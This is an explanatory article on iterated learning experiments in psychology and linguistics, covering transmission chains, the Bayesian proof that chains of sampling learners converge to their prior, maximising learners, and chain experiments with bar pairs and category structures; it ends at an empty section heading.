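# Iterated learning experiments: how human judgements and biases change as they pass from person to person

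## What is an iterated learning experiment?

An iterated learning experiment is a psychological experiment in which each participant learns from material that the previous participant produced, then produces the material for the next. Psychologists and linguists use such experiments as small laboratory models of how languages, stories and beliefs change between generations, and to find out what people expect before seeing any evidence. The general condition for iterated learning is that someone acquires a behaviour by observing it in another person who acquired it in the same way (Kirby, 2017, *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*). A child's first language meets that condition, but the height of a mountain learned from a surveyor does not, because the surveyor measured it.

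In one iterated learning experiment, a participant sees a few dozen pairs of bars on a screen, one pair at a time. Each pair has a horizontal bar of some length and a vertical bar of some height. The participant is then tested by seeing only the horizontal bar and setting the height that seems to go with it. The experimenter shows these guesses, errors included, to the next participant as the correct answers. That participant learns from them and takes the same kind of test, and the new guesses are used to teach a third. Participants aren't told that their answers will be used to teach anyone.

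This line of people is a transmission chain, and each position in it is a generation, even if all the members are students of the same age. The seed is the set of pairs that the experimenter made up for the first participant. Researchers usually run many chains and vary the seed. In some chains the two bars start out growing together, in others long bars go with short ones, and in others the pairing is random. If chains with different seeds end up alike, the seed can't explain the similarity, so it probably comes from the learners.

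A few dozen pairs never determine the rule, so learners have to contribute something themselves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a person who fills in a missing height has to prefer some of them to others. Whatever produces that preference is an inductive bias. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, describe inductive biases as assumptions about the world that let people choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Such a bias could be inborn, or it could come from experience, such as years of turning volume knobs.

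Probability theory gives the bias a number. Suppose a learner considers just two rules for the bars, "rising" (longer goes with taller) and "falling" (longer goes with shorter), and before any lesson gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. These two figures are the learner's prior. The learner also knows that people answer sloppily: someone who believes in the falling rule matches a long bar with a short one two times in three, and someone who believes in the rising rule still does so one time in three. Those fractions are likelihoods, the probability of the data if a given rule is true. Now the learner sees one long bar matched with a short one. Bayes' rule says how to combine the two kinds of number. With *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for the data,

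P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers. For "rising" the top line is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27; for "falling" it is 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.13. Dividing each by their total gives 0.67 and 0.33, which is the posterior, the learner's opinion after the lesson. The lesson spoke for "falling", and the learner still leans towards "rising", only less than before.

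With two pairs of that kind the posterior is even, and with three it favours "falling" by two to one. So the result depends a good deal on how much of one generation's knowledge the next gets to see, a limit researchers call the transmission bottleneck. The narrower the bottleneck, the more each learner's answers depend on the prior and the less they depend on the teacher.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, write the process as a sequence of alternating data and hypotheses (d₀, h₁, d₁, h₂, and so on). The second learner sees the first learner's answers, d₁, but not the rule the first learner had in mind, h₁. Under certain assumptions about how learners pick a hypothesis, a long enough chain converges to the learners' shared prior, whatever the initial data d₀.

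### Chains and other experiments

In an ordinary learning experiment, the experimenter gives everyone the same lessons and scores their answers by their distance from the truth, and one participant's mistakes don't affect the others. In a chain, only the first participant is taught the true answers. Each later participant learns from the previous one's answers, including any mistakes. A bias that everyone shares accumulates along the chain because it pushes answers the same way each time, whereas errors peculiar to one person tend to push in different directions. Because people in the same chain are not independent of each other, ten chains of ten people yield ten independent outcomes, not a hundred.

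Chains also differ from experiments in which people influence one another in groups. According to the methods review *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, information in a typical linear chain travels only down the generations, each person learns from a single "parent", and the roles of successive generations never overlap in time. In a typical replacement design, newcomers join a working group one at a time while veterans leave, and influence can run in both directions.

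It also matters whether participants have evidence of their own. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, describe a 1961 experiment in which Jacobs and Campbell seated groups in front of a point of light in a dark room. The light stood still but seemed to move, and confederates of the experimenters gave wildly exaggerated estimates of the distance. The experimenters then replaced group members one by one. Traces of the exaggeration survived for four or five generations after the last confederate had left, and then the estimates returned to those of people who had never heard it. Everyone in the room could see the light, so they could compare their own impression with the group's opinion. A learner in the bar chain has only the previous person's answers as evidence, and anything else that enters the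 chain comes from the learner's expectations or from noise.

An experimenter needs a control group of people who work alone on the same task to show that transmission did something individuals would not have done anyway. Mesoudi and Whiten criticise several replacement studies for lacking this control, including one in which successive generations built better paper aeroplanes and taller spaghetti towers. A single person with as much time might have managed the same. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) directly compared chains and groups with extended and repeated learning by individuals.

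### Origins

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method, which he called serial reproduction, and reported it in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a story or looked at a drawing and then reproduced it from memory, the next person worked from that reproduction, and so on. In a chapter reprinted as *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), Bartlett observes that a rumour, a story or a decorative design reaches its final form in a group after many people have changed it in turn, and he says that he designed the experiments to study the combined effect of those changes.

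According to Mesoudi and Whiten, Bartlett found that the material got shorter, losing details but keeping its gist. Native American folk tales contained supernatural episodes that made no sense to English participants, who left them out or replaced them with something more familiar. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory around what they already know, so reproductions drift towards what the people in the chain expect. Several studies over the next two decades largely supported his findings.

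Bartlett could not test that conclusion with his materials, however, because a folk tale can change in countless ways and nobody had specified beforehand which changes the participants' expectations should cause. Nearly any result could therefore fit the conclusion. Participants distorted the folk tales, which fits because the content was foreign to them. They also passed the folk tales on more accurately than any other material, which Bartlett explained by their knowing how a folk tale usually goes. A report of a cricket match, a subject the participants knew and liked, came out full of mistakes, which puzzled him.

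Later experiments have also cast doubt on Bartlett's best-known illustration. In the "portrait d'homme" series, an ambiguous drawing with that caption becomes a clear human face over successive copies. In *Bartlett's schema theory*, Carbon and Albrecht first asked seven students to rate how much the first six copies looked like a face on a seven-point scale, and the ratings rose from 3.0 to 6.6. They then tried to reproduce the effect in five experiments, but never found a systematic tendency towards it. In the largest, with 177 participants and six starting pictures, the average rating fell from 4.0 to 3.3 over six rounds. Explicitly telling participants to draw "the face" they had seen did not produce the effect either.

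The evidence for the broader claim is stronger when the material is easy to score. *Bartlett revisited* compares people who recall a word list several times with chains in which each person recalls the previous person's version. Recall of the original words held steady when the same person repeated the task, but declined markedly along the chains. False recall of related words that had never been on the list held steady in both conditions, so these words made up a growing share of what people recalled as the list went down the chain. This is a modest form of drift towards expectation, because people supplied the related words themselves.

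Linguists came to the same design by a different route, using computer programs instead of people. Kirby recounts how, in the late 1990s, several researchers tried to explain compositionality, the property of language by which the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. His example is "cyan pentagon", which any English speaker can understand even though it appears in none of the books that Google indexes. In the simulations, an artificial learner saw a sample of signals paired with meanings, worked out a way of signalling, and produced the sample for the next learner. The first sample came from a random vocabulary. Compositional languages emerged in programs whose learning methods had little in common. The simulations didn't include biological evolution, so the languages emerged without natural selection, which one might suppose built this ability into the brain.

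Kirby and others argued that the bottleneck produces structure. An arbitrary vocabulary survives only if every learner sees every word, because the words a learner has seen don't help them work out a missing one. A learner who notices a regularity can use it to fill the gap, so the next learner sees more examples of it. Up to a limit, the less data the simulated learners saw, the faster structure appeared.

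A sceptic could answer that the programs already favoured structure, and that the chain only displayed what the programmers had put in. Kirby grants that this was hard to rule out, since nobody could say exactly which preferences a given neural network or grammar-learning routine contained. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, avoided this problem by using learners who follow Bayes' rule, whose preferences are stated explicitly as a prior. They tested chains of these learners on a toy language with four meanings and four words. When the learners gave compositional languages half of the prior probability, the chains readily produced such languages; when the share was one hundredth, they hardly ever did. On this view, researchers should study what the learners assume, whereas earlier work had emphasised transmission itself as the source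 of structure. If the end of a chain depends on the learners' assumptions, an experimenter can also run one with people and infer their assumptions from the result, which makes the chain a possible measuring instrument.

### Three uses

Researchers now run chains for three purposes, and a result strong enough for one may be too weak for another.

The most ambitious use of these experiments is to model cultural change. When people in a laboratory pass on made-up labels for moving shapes and the labels become systematic, the experimenters want to draw conclusions about real languages. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, points out that a laboratory study has at most thousands of participants, each taking part for some minutes, whereas a language involves millions of people over centuries. Participants in a chain also can't reply to one another as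 speakers do. Aronowitz regards such an experiment as a simulation run on people, which can reveal a very general bias, or a structural reason why some languages are passed on more successfully, even if the mental processes in the two settings differ.

An experiment of her own, with the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, shows another hazard, which is that what a chain models depends on what its members believe they are doing. They passed explanations along chains of eight people. One explanation began as a textbook passage on how three directions and a time are enough to locate a fire in a dormitory, and ended as advice to "experience life" in four dimensions and keep an open mind. Thomas Icard, commenting on the work, suggests that people who are asked to explain something may think they should go beyond what they read and draw out a lesson, so they could change the text even if they remembered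 every word.

Measuring prior expectations is less demanding, because the bias under study is the participants' own and the experiment doesn't have to represent a distant society. The chain need not involve several people. Griffiths and colleagues use a participant's response on one trial to generate what either another participant or the same one sees on the next. If it is the same participant, the chain is called a within-person chain. In *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) divide the human experiments by what the researchers knew beforehand. Some use a task for which psychologists have already established the bias and check that chains arrive at it. Others look for biases that nobody has measured. The second kind depends on the first, because the end of a chain is good evidence of an unknown bias only if chains have arrived at the correct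 bias when it was known.

Iterated learning can help tell rival psychological models apart because small effects build up over generations. For example, one theory might be that people reproduce a bar's length with only random error, and another that they also shorten it by 3 per cent each time. In a single answer, the random error would hide the difference. After ten generations, the second theory predicts a bar about a quarter shorter than the seed, and the average over many chains would show it. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) applied this method to a dispute over how people predict everyday quantities such as life spans and film takings. In one model, people know roughly how such quantities are distributed. In the other, each person remembers two or three cases, and only the average over many people looks well informed. Both models could account for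 the single guesses that earlier participants had given, but they made very different predictions for a chain of guesses by one person.

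## Why should a chain of learners end at what they already expect?

The claim that a long chain converges to its members' prior is a theorem about idealised learners, and an example with two hypotheses, A and B, shows how it works. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Each learner sees one signal from the previous learner, adopts a hypothesis, and sends one signal to the next. They send the signal that matches their hypothesis (*a* for A, *b* for B) with probability 0.8 and the other signal, by mistake, with probability 0.2.

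The prior probability of hypothesis i is p(i), and the overall probability of the data d is p(d) = Σⱼ p(d | j) p(j). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is p(i | d) = p(d | i) p(i) / p(d).

After the signal *a*, the posterior probability of A is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. After *b*, it is 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. The learner then has to choose a hypothesis. Suppose for now that learners sample, which means they adopt each hypothesis with its posterior probability. Of 1,000 learners who see *b*, about 368 adopt A, although B is more probable.

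From these figures one can work out how a hypothesis passes down the chain. If the previous learner held A, the next one sees *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and so adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. If the previous learner held B, the next one adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. The general formula is

p(hₙ = i | hₙ₋₁ = j) = Σ_d p(i | d) p(d | j),

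where the sum runs over everything the previous learner might have produced. A sequence like this, in which each step depends only on the one before, is a Markov chain, and the full set of these probabilities is its transition matrix.

If many such chains run side by side and 70 per cent of them are at A, then in the next generation 14.3 per cent of all chains move from A to B (0.7 × 0.204) and 14.3 per cent move from B to A (0.3 × 0.475). The two flows cancel, so the share at A stays at 70 per cent. No other share stays constant in this way, so the stationary distribution is the same as the prior.

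### The proof

Griffiths and Kalish announced in 2005 that this holds for any number of hypotheses, and the proof in Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 paper takes only a few lines. Suppose that at some generation the probability of each hypothesis j equals its prior, p(j). Then in the next generation

P(hₙ = i) = Σⱼ Σ_d p(i | d) p(d | j) p(j)

= Σ_d p(i | d) p(d)

= Σ_d p(d | i) p(i)

= p(i).

The second line sums over j, using the definition of p(d). The third line is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by p(d). The last line follows because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. Learners divide by p(d) when they apply Bayes' rule, and this cancels the p(d) with which the data actually reach them.

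So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Griffiths and Kalish use a standard theorem about Markov chains to show that a chain gets there from any seed. The theorem requires that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and that the chain doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Without errors, the example would fail the first condition, because a learner who saw *b* would be certain of B and send *b*, so the chain would repeat its seed for ever. Even a small error rate prevents this.

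Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the seed affects the chain once, at the start, while every learner applies the prior again.

They also noticed that statisticians already used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to make random draws from complicated distributions over several quantities that may be impossible to sample directly. Gibbs sampling redraws one quantity at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others, and repeats the cycle many times. For the joint distribution of data and hypotheses, p(d | h) p(h), this means drawing a hypothesis given the data, then new data given that hypothesis, and so on, as sampling learners in a chain do. The known results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to chains of people. One inconvenient result is that successive draws resemble each other, so a hundred generations of one chain contain less information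 about the prior than a hundred independent draws would.

### Hypotheses and data

An experimenter sees what people produce, but usually can't see the hypothesis behind it. Griffiths and Kalish also prove that, in the long run, a learner produces data d with probability p(d), which they call the prior predictive distribution. This is the distribution you would get by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and having someone who holds it produce a signal. In the example, the long-run share of *a* signals is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. An experimenter who took this share as the prior on A would underestimate it, since the prior is 0.7. The experimenter could correct for this if the error rate were known, but in most experiments with people it isn't.

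The result for data also covers learners who never commit to one hypothesis. A learner who is 90.3 per cent sure of A can average over both possibilities and send *a* with probability 0.903 × 0.8 + 0.097 × 0.2, or 0.74. A group of samplers with the same posterior would send *a* equally often. Nobody looking only at the signals could tell the two kinds of learner apart, and their chains settle on the same distribution of signals.

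### How fast a chain settles

In the example, each generation multiplies the remaining distance from 0.7 by 0.32, the difference between the two chances of adopting A (0.796 − 0.475). This factor is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix (the first is always 1). The probability of being at A over the next three generations is 0.48, 0.63 and 0.68 for a chain that starts at B, and 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71 for one that starts at A. By the third generation, the starting point changes the probability by only about 0.03.

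Chains take much longer to converge when each learner sees more signals. The factor rises to 0.51 with two signals instead of one, and to 0.95 with ten. The chain still settles at 0.7, but a learner who sees many signals nearly always adopts the teacher's hypothesis. With ten signals per learner, a chain that starts at B has only a 0.30 probability of being at A ten generations later. In Griffiths and Kalish's simulations with an artificial language, chains also stayed with one language for longer stretches as learners saw more examples, but the share of time they spent on each language didn't change.

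A narrow transmission bottleneck, in which each learner sees only a few examples, makes a chain of samplers converge sooner without changing where it ends. Speed matters in experiments because laboratory chains seldom run much beyond ten people. If each person sees many examples, a chain may stop while it still largely reflects the material given to the first person.

### What the theorem assumes

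All members of the chain must consider the same hypotheses, give them the same prior and choose between them in the same way. But people differ, and *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews earlier modelling which found that a chain of people with different biases may express mainly the stronger biases.

Learners must also be right about how the data are produced. In the example, they know that one signal in five is wrong. If they believed that only one in twenty was wrong, while the actual error rate stayed at one in five, they would trust each signal too much. The two p(d) terms in the proof would no longer cancel, and the chain would settle at 0.59. Griffiths and Kalish describe this requirement as consistency between learning and production, meaning that people must judge others' output by the same probabilities that govern their own.

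A third condition is that each learner's only evidence is the previous learner's output. If learners can also observe the world directly, they bring in new information at every generation, and the chain no longer has to end at the prior.

Each generation need not be a single learner. Griffiths and Kalish also consider a very large population in which everyone learns from a randomly chosen member. If no hypothesis gives its holders an advantage, the share of the population that holds A approaches the probability of A at which a single chain would settle.

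The remaining assumption is that learners sample, and changing it alters the result most.

### Learners who maximise

Sampling can look strange, because a learner who has seen *b* adopts A more than a third of the time despite thinking B more probable. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should always adopt the most probable hypothesis, a strategy statisticians call maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

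If the learners in the example maximise, they follow the signal, adopting A after *a* and B after *b*, when the posterior for A is 0.368. A learner adopts A with probability 0.8 if their predecessor held A and 0.2 if their predecessor held B. The probability of A therefore settles at 0.5, which doesn't reflect the learners' prior of seven to three in favour of A.

If the prior on A is raised to 0.85, the posterior for A after *b* is 0.17/0.29, or 0.59, so the learner adopts A even then. Everybody from the second generation on holds A, and the chain settles at 1. A chain of maximisers shows no sign of the bias until the prior passes 0.8, the reliability of a signal, at which point the outcome changes abruptly to everybody holding A. A chain of samplers would settle at the prior in both cases, 0.7 and 0.85.

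When each lesson has two signals, conflicting signals cancel out, and a maximiser falls back on the prior and adopts A, however slight the preference. Only two *b*s lead to B. Someone who holds A sends two *b*s 4 per cent of the time, while someone who holds B sends at least one *a* 36 per cent of the time. The chain therefore settles at a probability of A of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04), which is 0.9. Any prior for A from 0.51 up to 0.94 gives the same result.

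People may well fall somewhere between sampling from the posterior and maximising it. With two signals and a prior of 0.7, samplers settle at 0.7 and maximisers at 0.9, while learners who choose in proportion to the square of the posterior settle at 0.78.

Griffiths and Kalish also found a statistical counterpart for maximising. It is a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm that alternates between filling in missing data at random and choosing the best hypothesis for the completed data. They therefore expect a chain of maximisers to cluster around the hypothesis with the highest prior, more loosely if hypotheses easily change into one another. This is only a rough guide, since there is no clustering in the example with one signal and a prior of 0.7.

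### Strong and weak biases with the same culture

The theorem for samplers conflicted with linguists' earlier simulations of iterated learning. In those simulations, the size of the bottleneck determined whether a structured language appeared, but under the theorem it has no effect on where a chain ends. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, traced the disagreement to how learners choose a hypothesis. Many of the learning methods in the older simulations amount to maximising rather than sampling. The journal version, published under the same title (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007), has become the standard reference for the argument.

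Their model looks at regularity in languages with four meanings. Each meaning belongs to one of four classes, much as an English verb forms its past tense with "-ed" or in some other way, so there are 256 possible languages. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class, and fully irregular if each has a different one. A learner sees some randomly chosen meanings along with their classes, but the class shown is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

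The prior comes from a standard formula with one adjustable parameter, which expresses the expectation that new cases will resemble old ones. Dowman and colleagues set it so that the expectation was weak: any one fully regular language was 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language. They then calculated where a chain of maximisers would settle. They give the probability of a single language of each type, and multiplying by the number of languages of that type gives these shares, in per cent:

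| Classes of the four meanings | Number of languages | Prior | Ten examples | Six examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 2 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| Three the same, one different | 48 | 21 | 36 | 27 | 16 |
| Two pairs | 36 | 15 | 2 | under 1 | 0 |
| One pair, two others | 144 | 53 | 5 | 2 | under 1 |
| All different | 24 | 8 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |

When maximisers learn from three examples each, fully regular languages rise from 2 per cent of the prior to 84 per cent of the outcome. In a chain of samplers they would have stayed at 2 per cent. The reason is the same as with two conflicting signals. Three examples always leave out at least one of the four meanings, and the learner has only the prior to guide the choice of signal for a missing meaning. A maximiser then always picks the regular option, even if it is only slightly more probable. Ten random examples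 still miss at least one meaning in about a fifth of lessons, which is enough to make regular languages dominant.

The strength of the bias matters much less than its direction. Kirby's lecture slides, *Simulating Language 8*, compare two settings of the parameter. In the first, a fully regular language is 24 times as probable beforehand as a fully irregular one, and in the second it is only about 1.16 times as probable. Maximisers settle at the same mixture of languages in both. Kirby later wrote that the existence of the bias is important and its strength makes no difference. This is a little too strong as a general rule, because the two-hypothesis chain with one signal changes completely when the prior passes 0.8. Dowman and colleagues say more carefully that the strength of the bias often has no effect, and that the order in which it ranks the languages matters most.

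Griffiths and Kalish's toy language with four meanings and four words shows how much can depend on that order. Their learners considered four compositional languages and 256 arbitrary ones, and four of the arbitrary ones were word-for-word doubles of the compositional ones. No evidence could separate a compositional language from its double, so a maximiser choosing between them always chose the one with the higher prior. When the compositional languages together had one hundredth of the prior, each double ranked above its compositional counterpart, and learners never chose a compositional language. When their share was one half, learners who saw a single example chose only compositional languages. The ranking reverses at a share of one sixty-fifth, so a small change in the prior near that point can change which language learners choose.

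In a version with eight meanings, Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings more common than others. The common meanings stayed irregular more often, because a learner who has seen the irregular form doesn't need to guess. The ten most common English verbs are also all irregular in the past tense.

### From universals to innate constraints

Some properties, such as compositionality, occur in every known human language. Linguists have traditionally explained these universals by inborn constraints on what a child can learn. How well the universals support that explanation depends on how learners choose a language from what they hear.

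If learners sample, a property that occurs in 99 per cent of languages needs a prior of 0.99, and the traditional inference is sound within its limits, whereas if they maximise, a prior barely above one half may be enough. Researchers can't tell which from the end of the chain. With two signals per lesson, samplers with a prior of 0.9 and maximisers with a prior of 0.55 both settle at 0.9. Kirby concludes that researchers cannot simply infer the properties of the language faculty from the languages they observe. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that the strength of a constraint may be unrelated to how strongly it shows across languages.

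Neither argument implies that learners have no biases. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior, no type of language was clearly preferred at the end. The inference can also go wrong in both directions. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) combined a Bayesian model with a matching experiment on adults. They report that weak biases can have strong effects on a language, while strong biases can have weak effects or none. The chain of maximisers is a small example of the second case, because it favoured A by seven to three but settled at 0.5.

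Even for samplers, universals do not by themselves establish inborn constraints, for two reasons. First, the prior in these models covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and experience from outside language. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language, and they warn against treating it as a list of inborn rules about grammar. Second, languages may not have had time to reach the stationary distribution. Kirby identifies universals with that distribution on the assumption that language is old enough for all traces of the first one to have vanished. But chains settle slowly when each learner sees many examples, and a child hears a very large number of sentences. Some of what languages have in common could still be inherited from their ancestors.

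Kirby describes a simulation by Thompson, Kirby and Smith of how natural selection shapes learners' biases. Many genes each contribute a little to a learner's prior preference between two types of language, and the learners whose language best matches that of their own generation pass on their genes. One run began with learners who had no preference, and another with learners who could acquire only the first type. In both runs, almost everybody ended up speaking the first type, but the inborn preference for it was very weak. Learners with weak and strong preferences ended up speaking alike, so selection could not favour the strong ones, and mutation weakened the preference. Strong constraints evolved only when the modellers removed cultural transmission and let the genes alone determine each learner's language.

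Selection might also act on the choice between sampling and maximising. Maximisers recover their teacher's hypothesis more often. In the example with one signal and a prior of 0.7, successive learners in a settled chain agree 80 per cent of the time if they maximise and 71 per cent if they sample. This is an advantage if communication depends on speaking like one's neighbours. Smith and Kirby compare the two rival models on this basis in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, and favour the cultural explanation. Such arguments concern which learners would have done well in the past, so observation is still needed to find out how people choose.

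### Do people sample or maximise?

The best-known evidence for sampling is probability matching. Suppose a light comes on at the left in 70 per cent of trials and at the right in the rest, in no predictable order. Someone who always guessed left would be correct 70 per cent of the time. Many people guess left on only roughly 70 per cent of trials, which makes them correct 58 per cent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish cite two reviews of such experiments and call the phenomenon robust. They add that many successful models of categorisation and choice treat the frequency of a response as if it were a posterior probability. This is weaker support, because it is an assumption built into those models and not tested in isolation there. Guessing where a light will appear is also rather different from learning a language, and Griffiths and Kalish concede that researchers had not studied in any depth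 whether language learners sample.

One guess per person can't show whether people draw their guesses from the posterior or would give the same best guess every time. In the earlier study of everyday predictions that Lewandowsky and colleagues set out to re-examine, the researchers compared the median of participants' single guesses with the median of the ideal posterior. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that the result fits both possibilities equally well. Asking one person the same question repeatedly would be more informative, provided they didn't remember their earlier answers, because the answers should vary only if the person is drawing them from the posterior.

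An experimenter can use chains to test whether people sample or maximise by changing the number of examples per lesson. This should not affect where the chain ends if people sample, but it may if they maximise. The chains have to be long, because more examples make a chain settle more slowly. Chains of samplers that have not settled after ten generations will also end in different places, and the experimenter could mistake the samplers for maximisers.

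An experimenter can recover people's prior probabilities from a chain of samplers, but a chain of maximisers may not even show which hypothesis people favour. In the examples so far, the favoured hypothesis never ended up less common than its rival, though it can if its holders are less reliable teachers. Suppose that people who hold A send the wrong signal three times in ten, people who hold B do so once in ten, everyone knows this, and everyone gives A a prior of 0.55. After one signal, maximisers again adopt whichever hypothesis matches it. A is therefore three times as likely as B to be replaced at each step, and the probability that a learner holds A settles at 0.25.

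## What happened when people learned numerical relations and categories in chains?

Griffiths and Kalish, working with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, first used the pairs of bars to test their theorem on people. They chose this task because earlier experiments had shown what relation people expect. Participants' first guesses had followed a rising straight line, and they had needed less training to learn that relation than any other. If people behave like the learners in the theorem, a chain should end at a rising straight line whatever its seed.

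### Rising and falling lines

The experiment, published in 2007, placed 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine, with eight chains for each of four seeds. Each bar's length had a value from 1 to 100. In the first seed, the vertical bar had the same value as the horizontal bar. In the second, the vertical bar's value was 101 minus the horizontal bar's, so long bars went with short ones. In the third, which was U-shaped, short and long horizontal bars went with tall vertical bars, and medium ones went with short vertical bars. The fourth paired the values at random.

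Each student saw 50 horizontal bars, one at a time, and set a height for each with a slider. The correct height then appeared beside the answer. If the answer was more than five points out, a tone sounded and the student had to move the slider to the correct height. The student then took a test without corrections on 50 bars, half from the training set and half new. These 50 answers became the next student's training set.

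By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising line, three had reached a falling line and one had not settled. The total of 28 overstates the support for the theory, because it includes eight chains that started with a rising line and kept it, which would also happen if people simply copied their teachers well. The other 24 chains are the real test, and 20 of them ended at a rising line.

The chains seeded with a falling line are the most informative. In all eight, at least one student reproduced a clear falling line, so students could learn it. Falling lines also appeared in two chains that started from random pairs and in one that started from the U-shape. Seven of these 11 chains had switched to a rising line by the end. None of the chains seeded with a rising line produced a falling one.

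Earlier evidence that people prefer rising lines keeps the argument from being circular. Without it, the experimenters would have had to infer the preference from where the chains ended, then use it to explain why they ended there. With it, they could make a prediction that would have failed if the answers had become random, jumped unpredictably from one solution to another, or settled on a compromise between the seed and the bias.

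The three experimenters said they would need considerably more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution and to map it in detail. Three falling lines in 24 chains, for example, don't show that people give the falling line a prior of one in eight, because two of those three chains had started at a falling line and had only nine generations to leave it. The result also fits both maximisers and samplers, since both would favour the rising line. The experiment therefore establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its strength.

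### Six types of category

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used a task with a short, complete list of hypotheses, whereas nobody can list every relation between two bars that a student might have in mind. Their participants saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. This made eight possible amoebae, and a species consisted of four of them.

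The 70 ways to pick four nuclei out of eight fall into six types, which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. In Type I, a single feature decides membership, as in "all the black ones". Type II needs two features, as in "black and round, or white and square". Types III, IV and V follow one feature with an exception, such as three black nuclei and a white one. Type VI needs all three features, as in the set of large black round, large white square, small black square and small white round nuclei, any two of which share exactly one feature. People memorising such categories find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and Type VI hardest.

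On each trial, the computer showed two members of a species along with all 15 categories that contained both, and the participant chose one category. The computer then drew two members of that category at random to use as the examples on the chain's next trial. Each chain ran within a single person, and every participant completed six ten-round chains, one seeded with each type. An equal number of trials, mixed in with these, used examples unrelated to the participant's earlier choices. From the fourth round on, choices in the chains differed reliably from those on the unrelated trials.

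The mathematics is simpler here than with the bars. Every category has four members, so each of the 15 on the screen was equally likely to produce the two examples. The likelihoods cancel, which leaves

P(h | d) = P(h) / Σ P(h′),

where the sum runs over those 15 categories. How often people choose a category therefore reveals its prior relative to the other 14. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior of each type from all the choices, and did the same in a second experiment with three examples per trial. Dividing by the number of categories of a type gives the prior of a single category. In per cent:

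| Type | Number of categories | Prior of the type, two examples | Prior of the type, three examples | Prior of a single category, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 68.7 | 65.1 | 11.45 |
| II | 6 | 13.6 | 19.5 | 2.27 |
| III | 24 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| IV | 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| V | 24 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| VI | 2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.95 |

We can use these figures to calculate how a chain should develop. If the two examples differ only in size, people should choose a Type I category 82 per cent of the time. If the examples differ in all three features, no Type I category contains both, and Type II should be the most common choice at 68 per cent. A chain that starts with Type VI should have a 61 per cent chance of being at Type I after one choice, close to the long-run chance of 69 per cent. The real chains changed very little after the second or third round, and the predicted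 and observed proportions correlated at 0.997.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the priors came from the same people's choices. Griffiths and colleagues also used the model to identify participants who seemed to be clicking at random, and excluded 48 of the 117. The close fit mainly shows that people responded to the examples in front of them and that the history of the chain made little difference. The agreement with the 1961 order of difficulty is better evidence, because that order came from different people doing a different task.

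The agreement is good for Types I and II, but Type VI doesn't fit. A single Type VI category has about six times the prior probability of a Type V one, although people find Type VI hardest to learn. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that their participants, who could see all the options and had nothing to memorise, noticed how symmetrical the Type VI categories are. If so, the prior that a chain reveals depends on the task, and the same people might show a different one when they have to rely on memory.

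With three examples per trial, only five categories remained possible. For samplers, more evidence should slow the chains down without changing where they end. The estimated priors did stay much the same, and the chains were slower and still changing after ten rounds. Chains seeded with Type VI could reach Type I only through a third type, because any three members of a Type VI category rule out every Type I category. In these chains, Type V became more common first and Type I took over later, as the model predicted.

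These chains also provide evidence on whether people sample or maximise. When someone sees three members of a Type VI category, that category has by far the highest prior of the five on the screen, so maximisers with these priors would choose it every time and the chain would stay there. With two examples, chains of maximisers would all have ended at Type I, but participants chose other types about three times in ten. So the participants were not maximisers with a common prior. They may have been samplers, but people who always chose their own favourite category could produce a similar spread if their favourites differed.

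In a later journal article, *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, the same researchers added chains of different people to the within-person ones. According to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, some participants in that study saw non-members of the category as well as members, and the researchers found no systematic difference in outcome between the two kinds of chain.

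### Prototypes and exemplars

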